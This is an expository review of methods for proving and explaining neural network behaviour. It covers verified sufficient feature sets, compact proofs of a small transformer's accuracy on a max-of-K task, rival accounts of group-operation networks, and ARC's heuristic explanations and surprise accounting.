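Most recent research is on making the search faster. The method in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* first builds a smaller network by merging units that behave similarly across the region. For each class, the smaller network outputs a range that contains the original network's output. If the lowest value in the winning class's range is above the highest value in every other range, the features held fixed are sufficient for the original network too.

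If it doesn't stay ahead, the method takes a counterexample from the smaller network and runs it through the original. If the original's decision changes, the feature must stay in the set. Otherwise the merging was too crude, so the method splits some merged units and tries again. It starts with 10% of the original units and adds 10 percentage points at a time, up to the full network if necessary.

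The table compares this method with the ordinary search on the full network. The set sizes are averages at a fixed time limit of 100 seconds for digits, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for traffic signs.

| Images | Parameters (approx.) | Time to finish, ordinary search | Time to finish, with merging | Pixels kept at deadline, ordinary search | Pixels kept at deadline, with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
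| Handwritten digits | 400,000 | 208 s | 122 s | 409 of 784 | 204 of 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.2 million | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 of 1,024 | 308 of 1,024 |
| Traffic signs | 600,000 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 of 1,024 | 231 of 1,024 |

Both searches reach the same set if they run to the end. When time ran out on the digits, though, the ordinary search's set was twice as large as the other's, so the size of a set can depend on the time allowed as well as on the network.

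The proved sets seem to pick out sensible parts of an image. For traffic signs, 93% of their pixels fell on the annotated sign, compared with 60% for Anchors. This is only moderate evidence, because the photographs show little besides the sign, so even random pixels would often land on it.

### When the verifier runs out of time

A verifier with a time limit sometimes neither frees a feature nor finds a counterexample, and the usual practice is to keep such features. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) gives an example using a network with nine input features, trained on breast cancer data. The search freed the first five features, found a counterexample for the sixth, ran out of time on the seventh, freed the eighth and ran out of time on the ninth. It returned the sixth, seventh and ninth features, but that list does not show that the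 search found a counterexample only for the sixth.

De Palma and colleagues propose a "verifier-optimal robust explanation", which labels a feature as unknown if the verifier gave no answer for it. The search also lets the unknown features vary in later queries, which enlarges the set of inputs considered and makes counterexamples easier to find. In the example, the seventh feature becomes unknown, and the verifier now finds counterexamples for the eighth and ninth as well as the sixth.

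They regard the features with counterexamples as more important to the decision than the unknown ones. Their own example gives a reason to doubt this. The first search had proved that the eighth feature could not change the decision while the seventh was fixed. So either the seventh can change the decision without the eighth, or the decision changes only if both vary. The eighth is not more important than the seventh in either case.

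The new definition helps on large networks. De Palma and colleagues tested two networks, CNN-3 with about 25,000 ReLU units and CNN-7 with about 230,000, and allowed 60 seconds for each query on a single pixel. The averages below come from ten images per comparison for CNN-3 and only three for CNN-7.

| Network and images | Definition | Pixels kept | Of these, with a counterexample | Minutes per image |
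|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, digits | Standard | 248 | 0 | 45 |
| CNN-3, digits | Verifier-optimal | 255 | 160 | 10 |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | Standard | 461 | 0 | 150 |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | Verifier-optimal | 462 | 210 | 19 |
| CNN-7, digits | Standard | 452 | 0 | 239 |
| CNN-7, digits | Verifier-optimal | 457 | 207 | 74 |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | Standard | 731 | 0 | 425 |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | Verifier-optimal | 733 | 467 | 109 |

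Under the standard definition, every pixel in these sets is there because the verifier ran out of time, and nobody has shown that any of them can affect the decision. The sets are still proved sufficient, but they no longer identify pixels known to make a difference, which was their main advantage over a certified range. The verifier-optimal sets recover some of this advantage, since up to about two thirds of their pixels have counterexamples.

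All these results use a search program called FaVeX. It tests pixels in batches and halves a batch when the proof fails. Once a proof fails for a single pixel, FaVeX tests the remaining pixels one by one. It can also reuse the case splits from the previous query, and it looks for each new counterexample near the previous input that came closest to being one, varying only the newly added pixels. On traffic signs and a network with 100 hidden units, FaVeX cut the average time from 688 seconds to 30, while the average set stayed at 287 pixels. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation still takes about an hour per image on networks trained to be easy to verify, and that these networks are small compared with those in many real applications.

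Gomes and colleagues use an exact solver to avoid the problem of missing answers, but this limits them to much smaller networks. Their method tries interval bounds first and calls the solver only if the bounds fail to free a feature. In the two-unit network, the bounds would fail to free x2 and the solver would then free it, giving the correct set {x1}.

Using the bounds gives the same explanations as using the solver for every feature. The two approaches were compared on networks with fewer than 100 hidden units. For 20 handwritten digits and a network with six layers of eight units, the bounds cut the total time from 9,171 seconds to 2,513. On some of the smallest networks, computing the bounds took more time than it saved.

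### More than one minimal set

A decision can have more than one minimal sufficient set of input features, even when the verifier is exact and the region is agreed. Bassan and Katz describe a small network with three inputs, each 0 or 1, that puts (1, 1, 1) in a particular class. Holding the third input at 1 is enough to fix the class, whatever the other two are, and so is holding the first two at 1, whatever the third is. Both {third} and {first, second} are minimal.

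Changing the third input would not have changed the class, because the first two inputs are enough by themselves. Someone who sees only {third} could easily conclude that it would have. A rejected loan applicant who acted on such an explanation might change the one input it lists and still be rejected.

The search can find different minimal sets depending on the order in which it tests the features. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, the sets for digits averaged 153 pixels when the search tested the least sensitive pixels first and 231 when it tested them in their order in the image. De Palma and colleagues found a larger effect for traffic signs on a network with 20 hidden units, where the sets averaged 352 pixels with one ordering and 737 with another.

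One reply is to look for the smallest minimal set, which in the three-input network is {third}. This is harder than finding any minimal set, but Bassan and Katz can bound how far a given set is from the smallest. They search for single features and pairs that can change the decision when altered, and use them to calculate a lower bound on the size of every sufficient set. If the bound is 5, a sufficient set of 7 features is at most 7/5 times the smallest possible size. Choosing the smallest set is less arbitrary, but {third} isn't a truer account of the decision than {first, second} just because it is shorter.

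A better reply uses the fact that any group of changes that alters the decision must include at least one feature from every sufficient set. Otherwise, some sufficient set would stay unchanged and guarantee the original decision. In the three-input network, that means changing the third input together with the first or the second. A complete list of minimal sufficient sets would therefore give the applicant all the smallest groups of features whose alteration could change the decision. However, compiling that list can take exponential time, and the tools described here normally return only one set.

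### Inputs that would never occur

A sufficient set of features must guarantee the same output for every input in the region, including inputs that make no sense. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) describes a simple program that sorts small images into 0s and 1s. If the free pixels can take any value, they might form part of a cat. If the program then answers "1" for what was an image of a 0, the fixed pixels are not sufficient, even if they are sufficient for every image of a 0 or a 1. A small radius keeps the altered images close to the original, but still allows patterns of noise that no camera would produce.

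The standard reply is to restrict the guarantee to realistic inputs. A second program, the detector, checks whether an input belongs to the intended kind, and the proof only has to cover inputs that the detector accepts. Every set of features that was sufficient without this restriction is still sufficient with it, and smaller sets may be sufficient as well.

Amir and colleagues show that this can require much more computation. If the classifier is a decision tree, which classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, a search can find a minimal set of features in polynomial time, which means the time grows fairly slowly with the size of the problem. But detecting whether an image is realistic may well require a neural network even when classifying it does not. The search then has to account for that detector as well, and the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known method solves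 it quickly in every case. The search is already hard when the classifier is a neural network, but with a detector the verifier would have to analyse two networks together.

The detector is also only an approximation. If it wrongly rejects a realistic image, the proof does not cover that image, and the "sufficient" features may not determine the network's decision on it. Some users will not want the restriction, such as an engineer guarding against tampering, who needs to know how the network handles strange inputs. A patient asking about a diagnosis probably doesn't care about impossible sets of symptoms.

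### What happens between input and output

The definition of a sufficient set refers only to the network's inputs and decisions, so two networks that compute the same function have the same sufficient sets. The two-unit network and the single unit ReLU(2·x1) give the same output throughout the original region, and the minimal set for both is {x1}. But the single unit never receives x2, while the two-unit network uses x2 in both units and then cancels it. The set does not show this difference in how the networks reach their decisions.

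Researchers in this field could fairly reply that they are asking only which features determined the decision. A proof about inputs and outputs is the right kind of evidence for that, and it lets them apply the same definition to decision trees and neural networks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* goes slightly further and suggests that users can gain insight by watching the sets shrink as the merged network grows. But the merging groups units because their outputs are similar, which makes the proof easier without identifying what the units compute.

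The features may also mean little to a reader. When *Explaining, Fast and Slow* applies its method to medical safety texts, it changes a numerical representation of each sentence, so the 6.67 features in the average set are numbers in that representation, not words. Bassan and Katz suggest grouping related features, such as neighbouring pixels, into "bundles" that people can recognise. This makes the answer easier to read, but it still describes only the input. Learning how the network uses x1 would require examining the units and parameters inside it.

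## Short proofs of a small transformer's accuracy

Accuracy is usually estimated from a sample of test cases. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues instead proved lower bounds on accuracy over every possible input, for networks small enough to reverse-engineer. Their proofs use mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's parameters which algorithm it runs. Someone who knows the algorithm should be able to prove that the network is accurate without running it on every input. They therefore proposed judging how well people understand a network by how short a proof they can give and how good a bound it yields.

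### Finding and copying the largest number

The networks are transformers, the kind behind today's language models. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. In these networks, the tokens are the whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network reads four tokens and must output the largest, a task called max-of-K with K equal to 4. There are 64⁴ possible sequences, or about 16.8 million. Gross and colleagues trained 151 models from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of the sequences. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of all sequences.

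Each model has one layer with a single attention head, which combines information from different positions in the sequence. The head's query-key part scores every number in the sequence. The softmax operation then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The output-value part determines what each number contributes to the output, scaled by its weight. A direct path also carries the last number in the sequence to the output. The output is a list of 64 totals, one for each possible answer, and the model's answer is the one with the highest total.

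In the trained models, the query-key part finds the largest number and the output-value part copies it. The attention score rises by about 1.24 each time a number increases by one, so a number gets roughly 3.4 times the attention weight of the number one smaller. Given the sequence 12, 5, 30, 29, a typical model would put about 77% of the weight on 30 and most of the rest on 29. Each number then adds most to its own total, so 30 has the highest total and is the model's output. The copying is unreliable for roughly the seven smallest numbers, but this only matters when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of sequences. The direct path and the order of the numbers have little effect.

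### From an interpretation to a bound

To turn this account into a proof, Gross and colleagues write a verifier that computes a number from a model's parameters. They prove separately that, for any model of this type, this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. The complete proof consists of that argument and a record of every step the verifier took on the specific model. The record is much longer than the argument, so they measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the verifier performs. They leave the effects of rounding to future work.

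The verifier uses the interpretation to decide which calculations to skip. It assumes the worst case for anything it skips, so a mistaken interpretation makes the bound looser but not false. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) defines a verifier that takes the interpretation as a separate input and must return a valid bound even if the interpretation is wrong.

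The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy without using any interpretation of the model.

The "cubic" proof is much shorter because it only checks sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Softmax produces a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't harm the output more than the worst of them would alone. To certify 12, 5, 30, 29, the verifier checks sequences such as 12, 12, 30, 29 and 5, 5, 30, 29. If the model gets all the relevant sequences right, it must also get the original right. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, compared with the fourth power for brute force on four numbers.

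Proofs that take less compute use the fact that larger numbers get more attention. If the other numbers are far enough below the largest, they get so little weight that the verifier can assume the worst case for their contribution. The necessary gap is usually between 1 and 5. The verifier counts a sequence as wrong if another number falls inside the gap, which happens in about 6.9% of sequences for one model.

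These proofs also bound parts of the model separately, so they can miss cancellations between them, as interval propagation did with the two-unit network. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average effect of one part into the other before looking for the worst case, so that the two can cancel. This raises the basic sub-cubic proof's average accuracy bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with almost no extra computation.

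They tried 102 strategies, including brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants that take less compute. The table shows some of them, with compute and dimensions rounded to the nearest power of two and bounds averaged over the 151 models.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
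| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without moving averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Cheapest treatment of attention scores and direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3% | 2¹³ |

The reduction in computation matters more for longer sequences. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models on sequences of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and established an average accuracy of at least 88.4%. Sampling could estimate these models' accuracy more closely, but it could not rule out an overestimate.

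### Proof length as a measure of understanding

The last column of the table is Gross and colleagues' measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the values that the verifier has to look up because the interpretation does not supply them. Brute force requires looking up 64 totals for each of 16.8 million sequences, or about a billion values. The cubic proof requires about 16,000, and the proofs that need less computation require between 4,000 and 8,000. Across the strategies, proofs that leave less unexplained tend to be shorter, which is the basis for the claim that more mechanistic understanding allows shorter proofs.

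The evidence is weaker than the size of these numbers suggests, because most of the pattern comes from comparing brute force, the cubic proof and the group of proofs that take fewer operations than either. Within that group, the proof with simplified attention scores leaves fewer dimensions unexplained than the basic sub-cubic proof but takes more operations.

It is also unclear how much of the reduction in computation comes from understanding these particular models. Going from brute force to the cubic proof reduces the computation by a factor of about four million, but this step depends mainly on a theorem that holds for all one-layer, attention-only transformers, even those with random parameters. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs reveal little about what the model is doing until they reach the strategies that need even less computation. A short proof shows that somebody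 has found structure to exploit, but that structure may be common to all networks of that type.

The proofs can leave out some of what people would most naturally call the explanation. Gross and colleagues found that they could simplify the attention scores without using the fact that the scores rise steadily with the number. They warn that an automated search for short proofs might therefore never uncover that fact. They also tried to learn about the model from the proofs. For example, replacing the direct path with its average barely changed the bound, which indicates that this path depends little on the last number. But they say that their proofs produced no qualitatively new insights.

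Stated more carefully, the thesis is that a shorter proof shows more understanding if its bound is equally tight. Without that condition, the best proof would be the one-line argument that accuracy is at least 0%. The max-of-K results don't test this version very well, because the much shorter proofs all have looser bounds. Gross and colleagues give a reason to expect this: a shorter proof compresses the model more, and compression usually loses information unless the description of the model is perfect.

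### Faithful interpretations and structureless errors

The second finding concerns proofs of about the same length. The attention scores form a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number that could receive attention. The rows are nearly identical, so a verifier can save work by treating the table as one repeated pattern plus a small error. This works better for some models than for others. On average, the main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one.

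Gross and colleagues found that the bound was tighter in models where this ratio was higher, meaning the simplified table was more faithful to the real one. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the proved share of the true accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points for each increase of 100 in the ratio. The ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in that share among the models, and for 22% to 42% in the experiments with longer sequences. This is better evidence for the method than the comparison of proof lengths, because the strategy stays fixed while the fit of the interpretation varies.

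It also explains an apparent contradiction. More faithful interpretations give tighter bounds within a strategy, but across all strategies, proofs based on more understanding of the model have looser bounds. That understanding allows more of the calculation to be skipped, and the verifier must make a worst-case assumption for each skipped step.

Those assumptions weaken the guarantee most when the leftover errors have no pattern. Gross and colleagues call these structureless errors. If a hundred independent errors are each either 1 or −1, their total is typically around 10 in size, but a proof that uses no other information about them must allow for 100. In a transformer, the errors can also compound.

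The attention table is the product of four smaller matrices. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, removing the main patterns from each matrix leaves remainders that look like noise. Multiplied together, these remainders change the difference between two scores in a row of the table by at most 1.85. On the same scale, the score rises by about 7 from each number to the next, so the error is harmless. But multiplying out the matrices takes a lot of computation, which a short proof is supposed to avoid. A bound based on the most that each matrix can stretch a vector gives 43, and one that takes less computation, based on the sizes of the entries, gives 2,732. The difference in score between 0 and 63 is about 440, so with an error of 2,732, the verifier could not even rule out that the model gives higher scores to small numbers than to large ones.

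A more careful calculation lowers the bound that takes little compute to 97, but the proved accuracy is then only about 30%. So a poor bound may mean that researchers have misunderstood the mechanism, or that they understand it but have no short proof that the noise stays small. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation of why such errors don't build up. They suggest settling for claims about typical cases instead of worst cases, as the heuristic explanations in the next section do for the same model.

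### Proofs that explain and proofs that only establish

Philosophers of mathematics have long distinguished proofs that explain a theorem from proofs that only show it is true. One of Marc Lange's examples uses a calculator keypad, with the digits 1 to 9 in a square. Typing the three digits of any row, column or diagonal forwards and then backwards gives a six-digit number, such as 123321. All sixteen of these numbers are divisible by 37. Dividing each one by 37 proves this but makes it look like a coincidence. A better proof uses the fact that the three digits are always evenly spaced, so they can be written as a, a + d and a + 2d. The six-digit number is then 1221 × (91a + 10d). Since 1221 is 3 × 11 × 37, every such number is divisible by 37.

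The brute-force proof of accuracy is like the sixteen divisions. It gives the best possible bound but checks each sequence separately, so it does not show anything that the correct answers have in common. The shorter proofs are more like the algebra. They cover large groups of sequences together because, in all of those sequences, the smaller numbers get too little attention to change the answer.

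Mark Steiner proposed a different test in *Mathematical Explanation* (1978). On his view, an explanatory proof depends on a characteristic property of something in the theorem, so that if we substitute an object with a different property, the result changes accordingly. The shorter proofs partly pass this test. The same verifier works on any of the 151 models, and its bound falls as the attention scores depart from the simple pattern. However, a model that found the largest number in some other way could be just as accurate and still get a poor bound. The simple pattern therefore explains why this kind of proof succeeds, but only indirectly why the model does.

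It is also unclear what these theorems would explain. Lange holds that whether a proof explains a result depends on which feature of the result stands out, such as the shared factor of 37. The 70.2% bound doesn't correspond to anything about the model. It is higher than the 34.9% bound because its proof combines worst cases better, although the model's accuracy is the same. The model's near-perfect accuracy is the fact that needs explaining, and a loose bound proves only a weaker fact.

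### From average accuracy to one answer

A guarantee of at least 95.31% accuracy is an average, like the loan network's approval rate, so the model could still answer 12, 5, 30, 29 incorrectly. But the verifier reaches its total by certifying particular groups of sequences, so a reader can check whether this sequence belongs to a certified group. If it does, the proof guarantees that the model outputs 30. Gross and colleagues point out that this breakdown also lets them bound accuracy for other distributions, such as one in which large numbers are more common.

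The model is probably right even on a sequence that the cubic proof fails to certify. On average, it fails to certify 4.69% of sequences, while the models get 0.08% wrong, so the models are wrong on fewer than one in fifty of the uncertified sequences.

The model output 30 because the head put most of its attention on 30 and copies what it attends to. The guarantee alone does not provide this explanation, even for a certified sequence, and the explanation was available before anyone wrote the proof. The proof adds assurance that the details left out of the explanation cannot change the answer.

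### Rival accounts of the same network

An interpretation can look convincing and still be incomplete, as with networks trained on group operations. In one such task, the network is given two reorderings of five objects and must identify the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. The 120 possible reorderings, with this rule for combining them, form the group S5. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units.

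Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that the network represents each reordering as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and converts the product back into a reordering. Later that year, Dashiell Stander and colleagues recreated the experiment and concluded in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* that the units instead sort reorderings into classes called cosets, such as all those that move the first object to third place. In their account, each unit helps to rule out a class when the answer lies outside it.

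These are the contradictory accounts that Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite as a warning. Wu and colleagues concluded that both teams had described individual units correctly but had not worked out how the units combine. The matrix account leaves out how ReLU units carry out the multiplication, and the coset account allows many choices of parameters, some of which would perform badly. Wu and colleagues propose that the units work with a small set of vectors that every reordering shuffles among themselves. For S5, the main example is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Units built this way have both properties the earlier teams noticed.

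The verifier tests the new account by constructing an idealised network that follows it exactly. It calculates how far the correct answer leads in the idealised network and how much the real network could differ from it. If the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must also be right. The lead in the idealised network is the same for every pair of reorderings, so the verifier needs to check only one of the 14,400 pairs.

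Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. Brute force took an average of 2.20 seconds per network, and the new verifier took 0.75. The new verifier proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. For these networks, the proof is about a third as long as brute force and the bound is nearly as tight, a comparison missing from the max-of-K results. A verifier based on the coset account did not prove an accuracy above 0% for any network.

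The new verifier also returned a bound of 0% for roughly half the networks. Many of these departed from the proposed account, for instance because they lacked some of the necessary pairs of vectors. Among the 55% of networks with no such departure, the average bound was 91.7%. Wu and colleagues found the departures by investigating the networks with poor bounds, so the 91.7% partly reflects hindsight. Still, the failed proofs revealed gaps in their understanding.

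They treat a tight bound as strong evidence for an account, but a loose one as only weak evidence against it. The coset account contains real observations, and its bound of 0% may be due to needlessly pessimistic steps in the verifier. Experiments that alter parts of a network can seem to support a false account. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's experiments on a network for which the coset account could not be true, the results still pointed in the same direction as before.

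Some of the best evidence that the new account explains something does not depend on proof length. Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S5 much more often than another. Wu and colleagues explain the difference by the number of units each representation needs. The first requires a set of at least five vectors and the second at least ten. Because the network uses every pair of vectors in the set, the first needs at least 25 units and the second at least 100.

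### What makes one explanation better than another

Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call this fruitfulness, the ability of an explanation to account for observations it was not designed to fit. Fruitfulness is part of their "explanatory virtues framework", a list of properties they regard as signs that an explanation is true. They draw the list from four approaches in the philosophy of science, including Thomas Kuhn's criteria for choosing between theories and Hempel's emphasis on general laws. They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations.

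An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would improve the balance between how well it fits the data and how complex it is. The physicist David Deutsch illustrates the idea with two explanations of winter. A Greek myth attributes winter to a goddess's sadness while her daughter is away, but another goddess or another reason for the sadness would explain it equally well. The theory that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes winter allows no such substitutions, because each of its details contributes to the explanation.

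By these standards, the full arithmetic of a network is a valid explanation but a poor one, because it is very complex, treats every input separately and predicts nothing new. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard compact proofs as a promising way to evaluate explanations because these proofs favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. An explanation that makes vague predictions or leaves out the mechanism usually leads to a loose bound.

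This assessment is not entirely independent, since Jaburi also worked on the group-operation study. Its weakest point is its treatment of simplicity. The number of operations a verifier needs is easy to measure, but a proof with two million operations is no easier for a person to follow than one with four million. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves call the right definition of simplicity an open question. Proof length also doesn't measure fruitfulness, such as whether an explanation helps show why networks prefer one representation to another.

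### Attempts to reach larger models

Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that nobody yet knows how to obtain informative bounds for much larger models. They list a forthcoming paper by Jaburi and colleagues, *Fine-Tuning Neural Networks to Match Their Interpretation*. Its title describes one possible approach, adjusting the network so that it fits the explanation more closely. This could reduce structureless errors, but the resulting proof would be about the adjusted network. It would explain the original only if the adjustment left its mechanism intact.

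Another obstacle is that people have had to write a new proof for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate proofs from a crosscoder, a tool that describes a network's activity at several layers using one shared list of features. The proof bounds the error in this description layer by layer. Each layer's bound is the previous bound multiplied by the most that the layer could magnify an error, plus any new error the layer introduces. If every layer could triple the error and added 1, the bounds for the first four layers would be 1, 4, 13 and 40.

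Part of the new error comes from the proof treating features separately when they interact. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the strongest feature at a unit accounted for an average of 30% of the total size of the feature contributions there. Training the crosscoder to avoid interactions raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in the description. When the crosscoder was trained with a moderate penalty on interactions, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit in the middle layer preserved 63% of the performance that the full description recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

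The method gives informative bounds within a single layer of this kind, but its bound for the whole model is vacuous, so it doesn't yet guarantee anything about how well the model writes stories. The interaction error still indicates how much a feature-by-feature description leaves out at each layer.

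## Heuristic explanations and a Boolean circuit that always outputs TRUE

The shorter proofs by Gross and colleagues gave loose bounds largely because a proof has to allow for small errors combining in the worst possible way. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, funded that work and concluded from it that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC researcher Jacob Hilton explains why in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024).

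One reason is that a proof must cover every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions that are incidental to the behaviour in question. Hilton's example is an image classifier in which one unit detects curves and passes its signal to a later curve detector. To prove anything about the later unit from this connection, researchers would also have to rule out an "anti-curve detector" elsewhere that cancels the signal. In practice, they assume there is no such unit unless somebody points one out.

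The other reason is that a lack of structure is hard to prove. Nobody has proved that 0 makes up a tenth of the decimal digits of π in the long run, but there is a convincing argument for it. There are ten digits, and nobody knows of anything about π that favours one of them, so the best estimate for each is 1/10. This argument gives a reason to expect an even split without identifying anything that produces the zeros, and it would no longer hold if somebody found a pattern that favoured, say, the digit 7.

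ARC calls an estimate of this kind a heuristic explanation. It assumes no structure beyond what somebody has pointed out, and new findings can overturn it. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the usual default. If we know nothing about how two quantities X and Y are related, we estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages, E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. For example, if two conditions each hold for one input in a thousand and we know of no link between them, we estimate that both hold for one input in a million.

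### Counting surprise in bits

Surprise accounting is ARC's way of measuring how much a heuristic explanation explains. In information theory, an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so one coin landing heads carries 1 bit and ten heads in a row carry 10. The measure is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the phenomenon given the explanation.

One term, the surprise of the explanation, counts the things that had to work out for no apparent reason. The other measures how unlikely the phenomenon still is for someone who accepts the explanation. Hilton compares the two terms to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. Unlike length and tightness, the two terms share a unit, so we can add them. A lower total means a better explanation.

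Hilton's worked example is a circuit whose eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE, feed both a top half and a bottom half. In each half, seven gates combine the values in pairs until one is left, and a final gate combines the two results. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, and an OR gate does so if at least one is. NOT gates, which swap TRUE and FALSE, sit on some of the connections. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs, even though the arrangement looks random. The table shows how the total falls as the explanation includes more of the structure.

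| Structure pointed out so far | Bits for the explanation | Estimated chance of TRUE | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR gate | 1 | 0.75 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 0.78125 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output is as likely to be FALSE as TRUE, so the 256 outputs carry 1 bit of surprise each. Running the circuit on every input would prove that it always outputs TRUE, but it wouldn't lower the total surprise. Each check would come out TRUE for no stated reason, so the 256 bits would move from the outputs to the explanation.

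The final OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs. Hilton treats AND and OR as equally likely, so noting that this gate is an OR takes 1 bit. Given this, each output carries only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits.

The NOT gates follow a pattern too. Every connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. Exactly one connection in each pair has a NOT gate where the eight inputs enter. In the seven later pairs, including the pair that feeds the final gate, either both connections have one or neither does. Noticing this takes 15 bits, one for each pair.

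Paired connections therefore start with opposite values, so their correlation is −1. If they feed an AND gate in one half and an OR gate in the other, the outputs are also opposite. If both gates are of the same type, the correlation disappears on average. Nobody has yet pointed out a pattern in the gate types, so the estimate weights both cases equally, and the correlation halves at each layer, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. The two halves are then slightly less likely to both be FALSE, which raises the chance of TRUE to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. The 15 bits used save only 15.08 bits.

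Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Noticing this takes another 7 bits. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so each gate in the bottom half outputs the opposite of its counterpart in the top half. The two halves therefore output opposite values for any input, so the final OR gate always receives one TRUE and outputs TRUE.

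This explains the pattern across all 256 inputs. It also explains each single output better than the guarantee alone does, because it identifies what makes the output TRUE, though it doesn't show which half is TRUE for a given input.

The remaining 23 bits come from the matches between the gates. In a circuit of random gates, all these matches would occur by chance about once in 8.4 million attempts. They occurred here because Hilton chose the gates of the top half at random, copied and negated that half to make the bottom one, and joined the two with an OR gate. The circuit's structure therefore accounts for most of the original surprise, and how it was built accounts for the rest. Hilton suggests that if the total matches the amount of optimisation that produced a phenomenon, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. For a neural network, most of that optimisation happens in training.

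### When the best explanation is not a proof

The 23-bit explanation is also a proof, but heuristic explanations don't have to be proofs. Suppose the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that the output looks random. Hilton would not expect anyone to do better than treating the output as random. We would then expect about half the outputs to be TRUE, even if nobody could prove it without checking every input.

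ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a circuit with 100 input bits whose output depends only on the first ten. By chance, it outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten bits. An explanation can include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, but there is no further reason why the figure is 49% and not 50%, and the only way to find it is to try the combinations. Surprise accounting allows for such cases. If a network has memorised a list of facts, the list is a good enough explanation of its behaviour when no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

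### An estimate for the max-of-K transformer

ARC also tried the approach on the max-of-K model. Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) replaces worst-case bounds with estimated distributions. The method summarises the values each quantity in the network can take by ten numbers, which are the averages of the lowest tenth of values, the next tenth and so on. It computes the attention scores almost exactly, then presumes that the scores of different numbers in the sequence are independent of each other, and that the terms that make up the total for each possible answer are too.

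For a well-trained model, the method estimated an accuracy of 99.992%, and the true figure was 99.990%. For similarly accurate models, the cubic proof had guaranteed 95.31% on average and the basic sub-cubic proof 70.2%. The estimate is closer, but the results are not directly comparable because Wu's model took ten different numbers as input rather than four that could repeat, and Wu measured the average probability the model gave to the right answer rather than the share of answers it got right.

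A nearly perfect model is also an easy test, because any method biased towards 100% will do well on it. So Wu added random noise to the model's parameters to make 100 versions with lower accuracy. The estimates followed the true accuracies but were too high by about 2.5 percentage points on average, whereas a proved lower bound cannot exceed the true accuracy.

The estimate also probably falls short of a full explanation by ARC's own standard, which allows a total surprise of roughly one bit per model parameter. Wu had not counted the estimate's total surprise but strongly suspected that it exceeded this limit. Wu also did not know how to apply the method to a specific input, so it explains the model's average accuracy but not why the model gave a particular answer.

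### What counts as a typical circuit

The bit counts in the worked example depend on assumptions about circuits in general. The final OR gate counts as 1 bit only because Hilton compares the circuit with others in which AND and OR are equally likely. ARC calls this comparison group a reference class. One reader objected that an explanation must also specify which of the 15 AND and OR gates it refers to, which would add almost 4 bits.

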